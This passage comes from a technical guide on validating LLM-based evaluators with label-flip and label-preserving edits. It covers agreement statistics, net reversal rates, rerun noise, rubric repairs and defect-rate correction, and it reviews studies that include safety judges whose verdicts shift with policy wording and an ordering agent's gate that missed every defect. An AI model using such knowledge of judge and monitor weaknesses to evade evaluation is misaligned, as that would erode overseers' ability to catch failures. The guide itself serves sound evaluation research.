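This is slightly worse than chance, although the readers disagreed only three times. Suppose the tester adds 100 replies that clearly don't fit, and the readers again disagree on three, with the one-to-two split reversed. They still agree on 97%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.94, even though the readers are no better than before. The first set had no replies that both readers marked "no", so it could not show whether they would recognize a bad reply.

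The same effect appears in the ratings collected by Choi and colleagues, who report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 when a rating of 3 or more counts as harmful, and note that it falls towards zero when only 4 and 5 count. Under the stricter rule, three requests each have one "harmful" rating and the other 97 have none, which gives a kappa of −0.01. The 0.56 depends on four requests. The published figures imply that all three raters gave one of those four a 3 or higher, and if they had all rated it below 3, kappa would have been 0.24. A table of the ratings is more informative than either kappa alone.

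### What to disclose

"Humans verified the examples" could describe anything from two blind experts reading every conversation to one author skimming ten. Other people can judge a check only if they know who did it, how many items they read, whether they could see the intended labels, and what the tester discarded. The tie-breaking rule and any repairs belong in the report too. For the billing conversations, a sufficient statement might look like this, with invented numbers:

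The generator wrote 300 edits, 150 in each direction. Programs rejected 24 and the verifier rejected 46. Two former support agents, who had no part in writing the prompts, read the remaining 230 mixed with 150 real conversations, half of which were unresolved. They could not see the intended labels, the original versions or each other's answers. They agreed on the label of 198 edits, and a third reader, also working blind, decided the other 32. The team discarded 41 edits whose label had not reversed and 9 that were incoherent, which left 180. Nobody rewrote any edits. The same readers labeled a random 35 of the 70 rejected edits and found that 10 had reversed the label.

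The last sentence makes it possible to estimate the flip success rate before screening. Of the 230 edits that reached the readers, 189 had reversed the label. If 10 of 35 is typical of the rejected edits, about 20 of those 70 had reversed it too. The generator then succeeded in about 209 of 300 attempts, or 70%. Publishing the individual answers with the 180 edits would let others apply a different tie-breaking rule or grade the disputed labels.

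## Scoring the evaluator and reading the score

After the human check, the evaluator labels both versions of each remaining conversation. With two possible labels, every pair has one of four outcomes:

| | Edit labeled correctly | Edit labeled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Original labeled correctly** | *a*: verdict reverses as intended | *b*: verdict stays the same |
| **Original labeled wrongly** | *c*: verdict stays the same | *d*: verdict reverses the wrong way |

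The usual scores are all combinations of these four counts, and each of them loses some of the information.

### What each measure leaves out

For *N* pairs, *accuracy on flipped items* is the share of edits that the evaluator labels correctly, (*a* + *c*)/*N*. The verdict reversal rate, *a*/*N*, is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes in the intended direction. *Both-correct pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the evaluator labels both versions correctly. With two labels, these last two measures are equal, because a verdict can change in the intended direction only if both labels are correct. With more labels, they can differ. For example, an evaluator that moves from "resolved" to "partly resolved" after an edit removes the refund has changed its verdict in the intended direction but still labeled the edit incorrectly. Some studies count any changed verdict as a reversal,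 which gives (*a* + *d*)/*N*.

Suppose four evaluators label 100 pairs in which every edit turns a resolved conversation into an unresolved one:

| Evaluator | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Accuracy on flipped items | Verdict reversal rate | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| B | 65 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 90% | 65% | 70% |
| C | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 70% | 35% | 50% |
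| D | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

A, C and D are equally accurate on the edits, but D is this accurate only because it labels 70% of all conversations unresolved, a milder version of the constant answer that scored so well in the booking study. A and B have the same verdict reversal rate, although A misses 30 of the failures and B wrongly flags 30 good conversations. Counting every changed verdict, whatever its direction, overstates C's performance, since 15 of its 50 changes went the wrong way.

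Some testers drop the pairs in which the evaluator got the original wrong. Doing so would raise D's verdict reversal rate from 10% to 33%, because it would remove 70 of D's pairs. Publishing all four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

If one number is necessary, the best choice is usually the *net reversal rate*, (*a* − *d*)/*N*. It is 60% for A and B, 20% for C and zero for D. It also equals the accuracy on the originals plus the accuracy on the edits, minus 1, which makes it the same as Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing. *Balanced Accuracy* explains what *J* means in practice. Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *x* of its conversations, and the evaluator flags a share *t* of the failures and a share *f* of the good conversations. It then reports a failure rate of

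*y* = *tx* + *f*(1 − *x*)

A difference of Δ*x* between two chatbots' true failure rates therefore appears as (*t* − *f*)Δ*x*, or *J*Δ*x*. If one chatbot really fails 10 percentage points more often than another, evaluator A will show a gap of 6 points, C a gap of 2, and D none.

Choosing an evaluator by accuracy alone can mean choosing the worse one. In an example from the same paper, 8.3% of 1,000 test items are violations. One evaluator is 90% accurate with a *J* of 0.49, and another is 85% accurate with a *J* of 0.61. The second is better at comparing chatbots because it finds 76% of the violations, while the first finds 57%.

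### Scores need a margin

Many evaluators return a score, such as a number from 1 to 10, instead of a label. If the score falls from 9 to 8 when the refund shrinks from $30 to $15, the smaller refund may have caused the drop, or the score may have varied by chance. The tester therefore needs a *margin*, the smallest change in score that counts as a real difference.

The tester can set a margin by scoring identical text repeatedly. If 96 of 100 repeated scores differ by at most one point, a tester who uses a margin of two points will rarely count a random change as a detection. Each pair falls into one of three groups: a drop of at least two points, a rise of at least two points, or no clear change. The tester should fix the margin before scoring the edits, because it is easy to find a margin afterwards that makes an evaluator look good.

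Close scores are unreliable without a margin. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rate the same answers by ten models from 1 to 10. The average rating was 9.58, so most answers were nearly tied. When Ayyagari compared two models' scores on the same question, the result changed between runs in 5.4% of cases, including changes from a lead to a tie. It changed in 12% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 15% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

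A margin measures sensitivity, but a deployed evaluator may use a fixed cutoff. If staff read only the conversations that score below 6, they won't see one that drops from 10 to 7, even though the drop exceeds the two-point margin. They will see one that drops from 6 to 5, which falls short of the margin. Both the margin result and the cutoff result are worth reporting.

### How wrong labels change the score

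Some failed flips usually get past the human check. Suppose they make up a share *e* of the edits in the test. Let *s* be the evaluator's accuracy on the successful flips and *r* its accuracy on the failed ones, both measured against the correct label. On a successful flip, the evaluator agrees with the intended label when it is right. On a failed flip, the intended label is wrong, so the evaluator agrees with it only by making a mistake. The observed agreement is therefore

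*A* = (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*(1 − *r*)

If 14% of the flips failed, about the share of problem pairs in the RankJudge audit, three evaluators would score as follows:

| Evaluator | *s* | *r* | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 86.0% |
| Equally accurate on both kinds of edit | 90% | 90% | 78.8% |
| Makes the same mistakes as the generator | 90% | 0% | 91.4% |

An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the generator scores higher than a perfect one. This is a particular danger when the two models are related. A score above 1 − *e* is therefore a reason for suspicion. The same limit applies to the verdict reversal rate, since a perfect evaluator keeps its verdict when the flip failed.

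If the evaluator is equally accurate on both kinds of edit, the formula gives its true accuracy:

*s* = (*A* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

An observed 78.8% becomes (0.788 − 0.14)/0.72 = 90%. Under the same assumption, differences between evaluators shrink by the factor 1 − 2*e*, so a real gap of 10 points appears as 7.2. But failed flips are often borderline cases, on which an evaluator may well be less accurate. If *r* could be anything from 0 to 100%, an observed 78.8% is consistent with any *s* from 75.3% to 91.6%.

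The share *e* is also uncertain. With the RankJudge audit's interval of 9.0% to 21.5%, a perfect evaluator might score from 78.5% to 91.0%. *e* covers only the failures that remain after screening, so it is not the same as 1 minus the flip success rate.

### Medical replies written to pass or fail

The HealthBench experiment by Bagaria and colleagues shows why the four counts are more useful than the headline. For each of 500 conversations, the small model Mistral-7B wrote one reply to satisfy a rubric and one to violate it, and the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged each reply separately. These are the results for the 493 valid pairs:

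| Judge's verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both replies | 186 | 37.7% |
| "Satisfied" for both | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Violated" for both | 112 | 22.7% |
| Wrong on both replies | 88 | 17.8% |

Bagaria and colleagues call an unchanged verdict "sticky" and report that 39.6% of verdicts were sticky. But their counts give 219 of 493, or 44.4%. The 39.6% matches the share of violating replies that the judge passed, (107 + 88)/493, so it may be a mistake.

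The judge was right about 293 of the satisfying replies (59.4%) and 298 of the violating ones (60.4%). If its chances of being right about the two replies in a pair were independent, it would have been right about both in 0.594 × 0.604 = 35.9% of pairs. It was right about both in 37.7%, only nine pairs more. Independent verdicts would also have been the same for both replies in 48.0% of pairs, slightly more than the observed 44.4%. The results therefore look like those of a judge that is right about 60% of the time, and they don't show that the rubric's wording leads it to give both replies the same verdict.

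That is still better than guessing. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which studies how noisy text affects judges, uses a binomial test to check whether verdicts change more often in one direction than the other. The same test works here, because a judge that ignored the replies would reverse the right way and the wrong way equally often. Such a judge would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a split as uneven as 186 to 88. The net reversal rate is 19.9%, so the difference this judge measured between two chatbots would be about a fifth of the real one.

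Some of the errors may come from the test itself. Bagaria and colleagues ran their models at a *temperature* of 1, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, and they report no repeated runs. They inspected the pairs by hand to confirm the intended contrast, but do not report how many people did this or how many pairs they rejected. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the errors, though, because by the formula above, a judge that was really 80% accurate would score 60% only if a third of the labels were wrong.

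### Reversing the rubric instead of the reply

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the reply and reversed the rubric. They took 1,000 conversations with replies by two models, Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral-7B rewrite each rubric to mean the opposite. The same judge then applied both versions:

| Reply written by | Verdict changed | "Satisfied" both times | "Violated" both times |
|---|---|---|---|
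| Gemma | 168 (16.8%) | 8 | 824 |
| Llama | 322 (32.2%) | 31 | 646 |

These percentages are not comparable with the 37.7% for reversed replies, because here a change in either direction counted as desired. The reversed replies would have scored 55.6% by that rule.

Even the low figures may overstate the judge's performance. For Gemma's replies, the judge answered "satisfied" 13.3% of the time under one version of the rubrics and 5.1% under the other. Independent verdicts with those rates would differ in 17.0% of pairs, which is almost exactly the observed share. For Llama's replies, independent verdicts would differ in 32.7% of pairs, and the observed share was 32.2%. The changed verdicts are therefore little evidence that the judge detected the reversal.

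The rewritten rubrics could also be wrong. The opposite of "gives the correct starting dose" is "does not give the correct starting dose". If Mistral-7B wrote "gives a wrong starting dose" instead, a reply that mentioned no dose would violate both versions, and a judge that answered "violated" twice would be right. Bagaria and colleagues checked these pairs by hand too, but such a mistake is easy to overlook and could account for many of the 824 unchanged verdicts.

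Random changes in a judge's verdicts would go both ways, so a test of this kind is easier to interpret if the expected direction of change is known in advance. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five judges 200 agent transcripts, first with a strict safety policy and then with a lenient one covering the same risks. GPT-5.4-mini changed 123 verdicts, 122 of them from unsafe to safe. The other four judges each changed between 64 and 141 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe.

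### Running the evaluator again on identical text

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make a model's answers repeatable. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the same pairs of answers, at temperature zero through one cloud platform. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of comparisons between two runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.2%. The highest rate on any benchmark was 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences in the way servers process requests together, but did not test this.

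The verdicts changed mostly in close cases. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 40 of 50 questions in all ten runs. On the other 10, a pair of runs disagreed 32% of the time. A label-flip test may contain more close cases than ordinary data, because small edits can leave a conversation near the boundary between the labels.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, while Norman and colleagues recommend at least three, with caching turned off. With caching on, the provider may return a stored answer to a repeated prompt, which makes the evaluator look more consistent than it is. If the tester can't turn caching off, they can add a different meaningless code to each prompt to avoid stored answers.

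### Subtracting random reversals

Weng and colleagues subtract the changes that occur without any edit:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after an edit − share that change on a rerun

They applied this to rewordings of a safety policy that three annotators had certified as equivalent. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7.9% of its verdicts after a rewording and 6.8% on reruns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 4.3% and 0.7%. Haiku changed fewer verdicts after a rewording, but its excess over the rerun rate was larger, at 3.6 percentage points compared with 1.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, and the 1.1 could be chance. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also changed 6.3% of its verdicts on reruns.

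The comparison should use the same number of runs on both sides. Suppose a judge labels a transcript "safe" in 90% of runs. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a single run will disagree with the majority of three others only 12% of the time. If the tester compares a majority verdict on the original with a single verdict on the edit, subtracting the 18% removes too much. Weng and colleagues used the majority of three reruns as the reference verdict for each transcript, which may help explain why some of their excess rates are negative.

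The excess flip rate suits edits that should not change the label, but it is a poor measure for label flips. Suppose an evaluator calls the original resolved with probability *p* and the edit resolved with probability *q*, with independent runs. For a resolved original and an unresolved edit:

- the verdict reverses as intended with probability *p*(1 − *q*)
- it reverses the wrong way with probability (1 − *p*)*q*
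- two runs on the same text disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the original and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the edit

The net reversal rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*

which is exactly how much the edit changed the evaluator's tendency to answer "resolved". The excess flip rate, using the average rerun rate of the two versions, works out to (*p* − *q*)².

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, close to the HealthBench judge's rates, the verdict changes in 52% of pairs and on 48% of reruns. The excess is only 4 points, although the evaluator returns "resolved" 20 points less often after the edit. Subtracting the wrong-way reversals is therefore better for label flips. A tester who knows only the rerun rate can subtract half of it from the verdict reversal rate, because only half of the random changes go in the intended direction.

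Scoring also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash often returned answers that Weng and colleagues' software could not read. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% without those cases and 26.6% if each counted as a change. In Ayyagari's second pilot, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable until the software enforced a fixed output format. A tester should at least report how many verdicts are missing and calculate the score twice, once leaving them out and once counting each as a change.

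### Edits that should change nothing

If an evaluator consistently gives lower scores to text in the generator's style, it can seem to be responding to the flipped labels. Subtracting random changes in its verdicts doesn't remove this bias, but label-preserving edits by the same generator measure it.

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used such edits in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They tested 18 language models on 3,000 real transcripts from contact centers, where companies handle customers' calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the employee, such as whether they greeted the customer. The researchers changed details that should not affect the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked that each edited transcript kept its meaning. On average, the models changed 3.8% of their answers when they ran again on the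 same prompt. The table subtracts this figure from the average for each kind of edit:

| What changed | Answers that changed | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's name and pronouns suggest another gender | 6.8% | 3.0 points |
| Employee's name suggests another ethnicity | 6.0% | 2.2 points |
| Name and a few cultural or language cues | 9.7% | 5.9 points |
| More or less formal wording | 7.1% | 3.3 points |
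| Stronger or weaker expressions of empathy | 7.9% | 4.1 points |

More than half of the changes after a gender swap would probably have happened without it. The models also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and these scores changed almost as much on a rerun (3.4 points on average) as after a gender swap (4.1 points). These are absolute differences, so a rise and a fall of 10 points both count as 10. A label-flip test should keep the sign, because its result depends on the direction of the change.

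The name changes are the cleanest of these controls because a new name, unlike more empathy, could not reasonably change the answer to "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?" Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found the largest effects when they left the conversation unchanged and added information about the employee's past performance, which changed up to 16.4% of the answers.

The model with the highest average flip rate, 13.0%, changed none of its answers on reruns, so repeated runs alone would have made it look ideal.

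In a label-flip test, the same generator should write both the edits that flip the label and the paraphrases that preserve it, so that its style affects both equally. Suppose it removes the refund from the replies in 100 resolved billing conversations, and separately paraphrases the same 100 replies without changing the refund. After the removals, 62 verdicts change from "resolved" to "unresolved" and 4 change the other way, a net change of 58 points. After the paraphrases, 15 change to "unresolved" and 3 change back, a net change of 12 points. If the two effects add up, removing the refund accounts for 46 of the 58 points and the rewriting for the other 12.

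## Repairing an evaluator and checking it on real conversations

If an evaluator still fails to catch many of the missing refunds after these adjustments, the tester sorts the misses by the kind of edit and looks for a cause. The evaluator may not have received the evidence, its rubric may not count the fault, or its model may be unable to recognize it. The cause matters because a new rubric won't help if the evaluator did not receive the refund amount.

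### Finding the cause

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, varied what judges could see. A program planted single errors, such as a wrong dose or a skipped laboratory check, in correct transcripts of agents that work with medical records. Six open models then judged 416 faulty transcripts and the correct originals. Ghafouri's main measure is the same as the net reversal rate:

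| What the judge read | Net reversal rate, final answer unchanged by the error | Net reversal rate, final answer changed | Correct transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1% | 0% | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 46% | 16% | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 81% | 68% | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81% | 59% | 6% |

Rewriting the judges' instructions changed the net rate by at most 10 points when the evidence stayed the same. So a tester should first check that a careful person could find the fault in the evidence the evaluator receives.

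Errors in which the agent misreported a value from the records remained the hardest to catch. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation mentioned that the agent's value contradicted the record. Those judges had detected the contradiction, so the obvious repair is a rubric that counts a misreported value as a failure.

A judge can catch many more faults when its rubric names them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looking for flaws in written reasoning caught 31% of missing steps with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error. They wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning with either prompt. A prompt aimed only at missing steps caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 50% of sound reasoning. The tester should rerun the label-preserving edits after each change to the rubric, because a rubric that just makes the judge harsher will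 also catch more failures. It also helps to set aside half of the pairs before revising the rubric and test the new version on those.

Replacing the judge has less predictable results. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training, did worse than the general model in Ghafouri's test. Combining all six judges raised the net reversal rate only from 81% to about 85%, because they made many of the same mistakes. Adding a program that checked fixed rules helped more. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the planted errors, and the vote and the program together caught 97%.

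### Training a judge on flipped pairs

If better evidence and a clearer rubric don't fix the problem, the flipped examples can become training data. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, did this in October 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to check every step an agent takes. Their method works as follows:

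1. DeepSeek-V3.2 receives a query, a response and a criterion, and writes another response to the same query that should earn the opposite label.
2. DeepSeek-R1 reads the two responses in both orders and picks the one that satisfies the criterion. If either choice conflicts with the original label, the generator tries again, up to a fixed limit.
3. Each accepted pair becomes two training examples, one for each order, which ask which response satisfies the criterion.
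4. Qwen3-8B trains on these pairs together with the original single responses, learning to write its reasoning before its verdict. In use, it judges one response at a time.

The training-set sizes imply that about 3,140 of some 3,440 responses (91%) got an accepted counterpart. The paper reports no human check of these pairs. The audit only determines which response satisfies the criterion, so a pair could pass even if both responses fail, as long as one is less bad. Such pairs would add some label noise to the training data.

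Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for each of six criteria. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, on responses held out from the same collections:

| Criterion | Untrained | Single responses only | Pairs only | Two models merged | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
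| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| No unsupported claims | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool-call values come from the conversation | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Factually correct | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Ordinary training on single responses produced most of the improvement, and the flipped pairs added 2.5 points on average. The gain for harmful content was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same judge. Each model was trained only once, so some of the other small gains may also be due to chance.

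The main ablation concerns merging, an older method that trains one model on single responses and another on pairs, then averages their weights. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference with an approximation. For a single weight θ, training on both kinds of data at once gives

θ = (*w* *h*₁θ₁ + (1 − *w*)*h*₂θ₂) / (*w* *h*₁ + (1 − *w*)*h*₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the best values of θ for single responses and for pairs, and *w* is the share of single-response examples. The curvatures *h*₁ and *h*₂ measure how fast the error grows as θ moves away from each best value. If θ doesn't affect the error on pairs, *h*₂ is zero and θ stays at θ₁, whereas an equal merge would move it halfway to θ₂.

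The results fit this account. Merged models averaged 81.3, 83.4 and 86.6 with weights of 25%, 50% and 75% on the single-response model, and all three scored below that model alone. The study did not test weights between 75% and 100%, where the trend suggests merging would do best.

Other comparisons are missing. Joint training used nearly twice as many examples as training on single responses, and no run added the flipped responses as ordinary labeled examples, as Kaushik and colleagues did with film reviews. There was also no run without the audit and no comparison of small edits with large ones. Small edits are central to the paper's argument, but its published example is a complete rewrite that replaces a 33-word response giving pickpocketing tips with a 48-word refusal that offers advice on personal safety.

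The trained judge also beat the best untrained commercial model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, by 11.8 points. The comparison favors the trained judge because it had learned how each collection assigns its labels. For instance, the labels for human-sounding text came from a vote of five language models, and GPT 5.6 scored only 35.9 on that criterion. Excluding it, the trained judge leads the best commercial model by 9.5 points. For factual correctness, the training and test data could contain the same question with different answers, so a flipped training answer may have resembled a test answer.

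### Testing on failures from another source

A judge trained on one generator's edits can learn patterns in those edits instead of the criterion. If the generator always makes a refund wrong by halving it, the judge may learn to look for halved amounts and miss a refund sent to the wrong card. Zangooei and colleagues used equal numbers of good and bad originals, so the generated response was the right choice about half the time and a judge could not succeed by always choosing or always rejecting it. But a held-out set of the same generator's edits would share its other patterns, so the test needs edits from another model or from people.

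Some trained detectors do transfer. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained models to find false claims that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. On the main detection task, their F1 scores shifted by only 0.01 to 0.02 when two other models inserted the errors. The best detector also caught all 20 false claims that people had found in 1,161 real reviews, although with so few cases its true catch rate could be as low as 84%. It wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound material. If that rate applies to whole reviews, it raised about 250 false alarms.

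In a different task, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to recognize and correct errors planted in multiplication and Sudoku solutions. Gemma and Llama models did more than 40 percentage points worse on errors that models had made naturally than on planted ones. Correcting one's own reasoning is harder than judging a finished reply, but the result is a reason not to assume that planted errors cover the natural ones.

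Generated conversations can differ from real ones in ways that reading a single conversation wouldn't reveal. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten collections of counseling dialogues. Synthetic clients often ended up in a plausible emotional state, but their feelings depended less on what the counselor had just said than real clients' feelings did. The synthetic clients' most common emotions were self-doubt, fear and anxiety, while those in real peer-support chats were neutrality, gratitude and hope. That contrast may partly reflect differences between peer support and therapy. Still, synthetic clients responded weakly to the counselor across models and generation methods, which is another reason to edit real conversations rather than generate whole dialogues.

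Planted faults can differ in form from real ones, as they did on Mohammadi's support desk. Ghafouri's program created skipped checks by deleting the laboratory lookup before a medication order. A rule checker found nine faults among 587 unedited runs that the benchmark had passed. In all nine, the agent had skipped the lookup and then placed no order.

### An ordering agent whose gate missed the defects

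*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) examines the automated checks on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for one Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated the test conversations with the agent by simulating customers in scenarios such as large groups, cancellations and dietary needs.

An LLM judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could note a suspected bug. A separate gate passed or failed each conversation. Human reviewers read the full transcripts and tool calls. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had captured two of them (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate flagged none.

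The rubric explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues write that it had no category for the areas where most defects cluster, but their own count of 30 recurring problems puts exactly half outside it:

| Kind of problem | Number | Matching category in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or what the customer meant | 8 | None |
| Wrong knowledge or tool use | 8 | Partly, under intent |
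| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Breaking rules, such as ordering without confirmation | 3 | None |
| Failing to recover after a problem | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergies | 2 | None |

In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge scored problems with this scenario under brand voice. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 125 bug notes. Of these, 114 described trouble with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge scored 113 of those 114 under brand voice.

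The judge's notes could not have changed the outcome, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule. The gate's score of zero does not measure how many defects the judge could recognize. A label-flip test of such a system should record both the judge's notes and the verdict that the company acts on.

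Zhang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, adding the missing categories, connecting them to the gate, and showing the judge the cart before and after each turn. Ghafouri's results suggest that showing the cart would help, but connecting the bug notes directly to the gate could cause many false alarms. The judge wrote a note on 57% of conversations, whereas two people independently read a sample of 80 and at least one of them found a defect in 16 (20%). If the samples are similar, well over half of the notes concern conversations in which neither reader would have found a defect.

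### A judge that separated good and bad therapy sessions

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (March 2026) got a much better result in *TherapyGym*. Their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated therapists on 11 skills from a standard scale for cognitive behavioral therapy. They applied it without further adjustment to 133 sessions between people, 110 labeled high quality and 23 low quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 and the low-quality ones 0.13.

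The *AUC*, or area under the curve, was 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen high-quality session scores above a randomly chosen low-quality one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(*S*high > *S*low) + ½ P(*S*high = *S*low)

The two groups form 110 × 23 = 2,530 pairs, and the judge put the equivalent of about 2,350 in the right order. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. AUC covers all cutoffs, so it doesn't show how many bad sessions any particular cutoff would catch.

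These conversations come from AnnoMI, a collection of demonstrations, though Huang and colleagues call them real clinician-led sessions. *PhilHumans* (2024), which includes a description of AnnoMI by its creators, identifies the source as professionally produced training videos. According to *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025), the participants were actors, and the quality labels came from the videos' titles and descriptions. Like a generated failure, a video made to demonstrate bad counseling is bad on purpose, so it probably contains more obvious mistakes than an ordinary disappointing session.

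The task was also easier than the one in the ordering study, because the judge had to rank whole sessions of very different quality rather than find single defects. On simulated therapy dialogues, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with clinicians' ratings, about the same as the correlation between clinicians (0.58). The judge did pass one useful label-preserving test. When Huang and colleagues inserted therapy jargon into 320 sessions without improving the therapy, the average score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228.

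### Estimating the true defect rate

A developer often wants to know what share of all conversations are defective, and an imperfect evaluator can help to estimate it. The formula behind Youden's *J*, *y* = *tx* + *f*(1 − *x*), links the reported defect rate *y* to the true rate *x*. Here *t*, the share of defective conversations that the evaluator flags, is its *sensitivity*, and 1 − *f*, the share of good ones that it passes, is its *specificity*. Solving for *x* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from medical screening:

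*x* = (*y* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take an evaluator with 20% sensitivity, about the catch rate in the title of Zhang and colleagues' study, and an assumed specificity of 98%. If it flags 4% of conversations, then

*x* = (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 11%

Out of 1,000 conversations, about 111 are defective and the evaluator flags 22 of them. It also flags 18 of the 889 good ones, which makes 40 flags in total.

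With such a weak evaluator, the estimate is fragile. A specificity of 99% would raise it to 16%, 97% would lower it to 6%, and 96% would make it zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance when people label *m*₁ defective and *m*₀ good conversations to measure *t* and *f*, and the evaluator scores *n* others:

Var(*x*) = [*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *x*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)²

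With *n* = 1,000 and 100 labeled conversations of each kind, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 27%. Most of the uncertainty comes from *f*, so labeling 1,000 good conversations instead of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 2% to 20%.

The correction works well with a better judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and its conclusions stayed the same. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction is also useless for a gate that never flags anything, like the one on the ordering agent, because it cannot turn a reported rate of zero into a positive estimate.

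Label-flip tests can supply as many failures as the tester wants for measuring *t*, but the corrected rate is accurate only if the evaluator catches those failures as often as it catches real ones. Suppose the evaluator above catches 60% of generated flips and 20% of real defects. Using 60% for *t* gives an estimate of 0.02 / 0.58 = 3.4%, less than a third of the true rate. If the flips were subtler than real defects and the evaluator caught only 10% of them, the estimate would be 25%.

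The booking study shows how large this error can be. On the original MultiWOZ replies, Zephyr's counts give *y* = 25.0% and *f* = 24.4%. If *t* is set to 88.7%, the share of GPT-4-written failures that Zephyr caught, the estimated dissatisfaction rate is about 1%, but the recorded rate was 4.7%.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction can remain valid when the mix of conversations changes if the evaluator's errors depend only on the correct label. That condition often fails. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* applied the correction to easier items than those used to measure the judges' error rates, and 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's *J* on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for different models in that subject could give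 high confidence that the worse model is better.

Reading real conversations that the evaluator did not flag gives a safer estimate. In the example of 1,000, a team could read all 40 flagged conversations and a random 200 of the other 960. Suppose they find 22 defects in the first group and 19 in the second. The estimated total is 22 + 960 × 19/200 ≈ 113, or 11%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 16%. This requires 240 human labels but no assumption about generated failures. The team can also sort the 19 missed defects by type and compare them with the generator's edits before writing the next set of examples.
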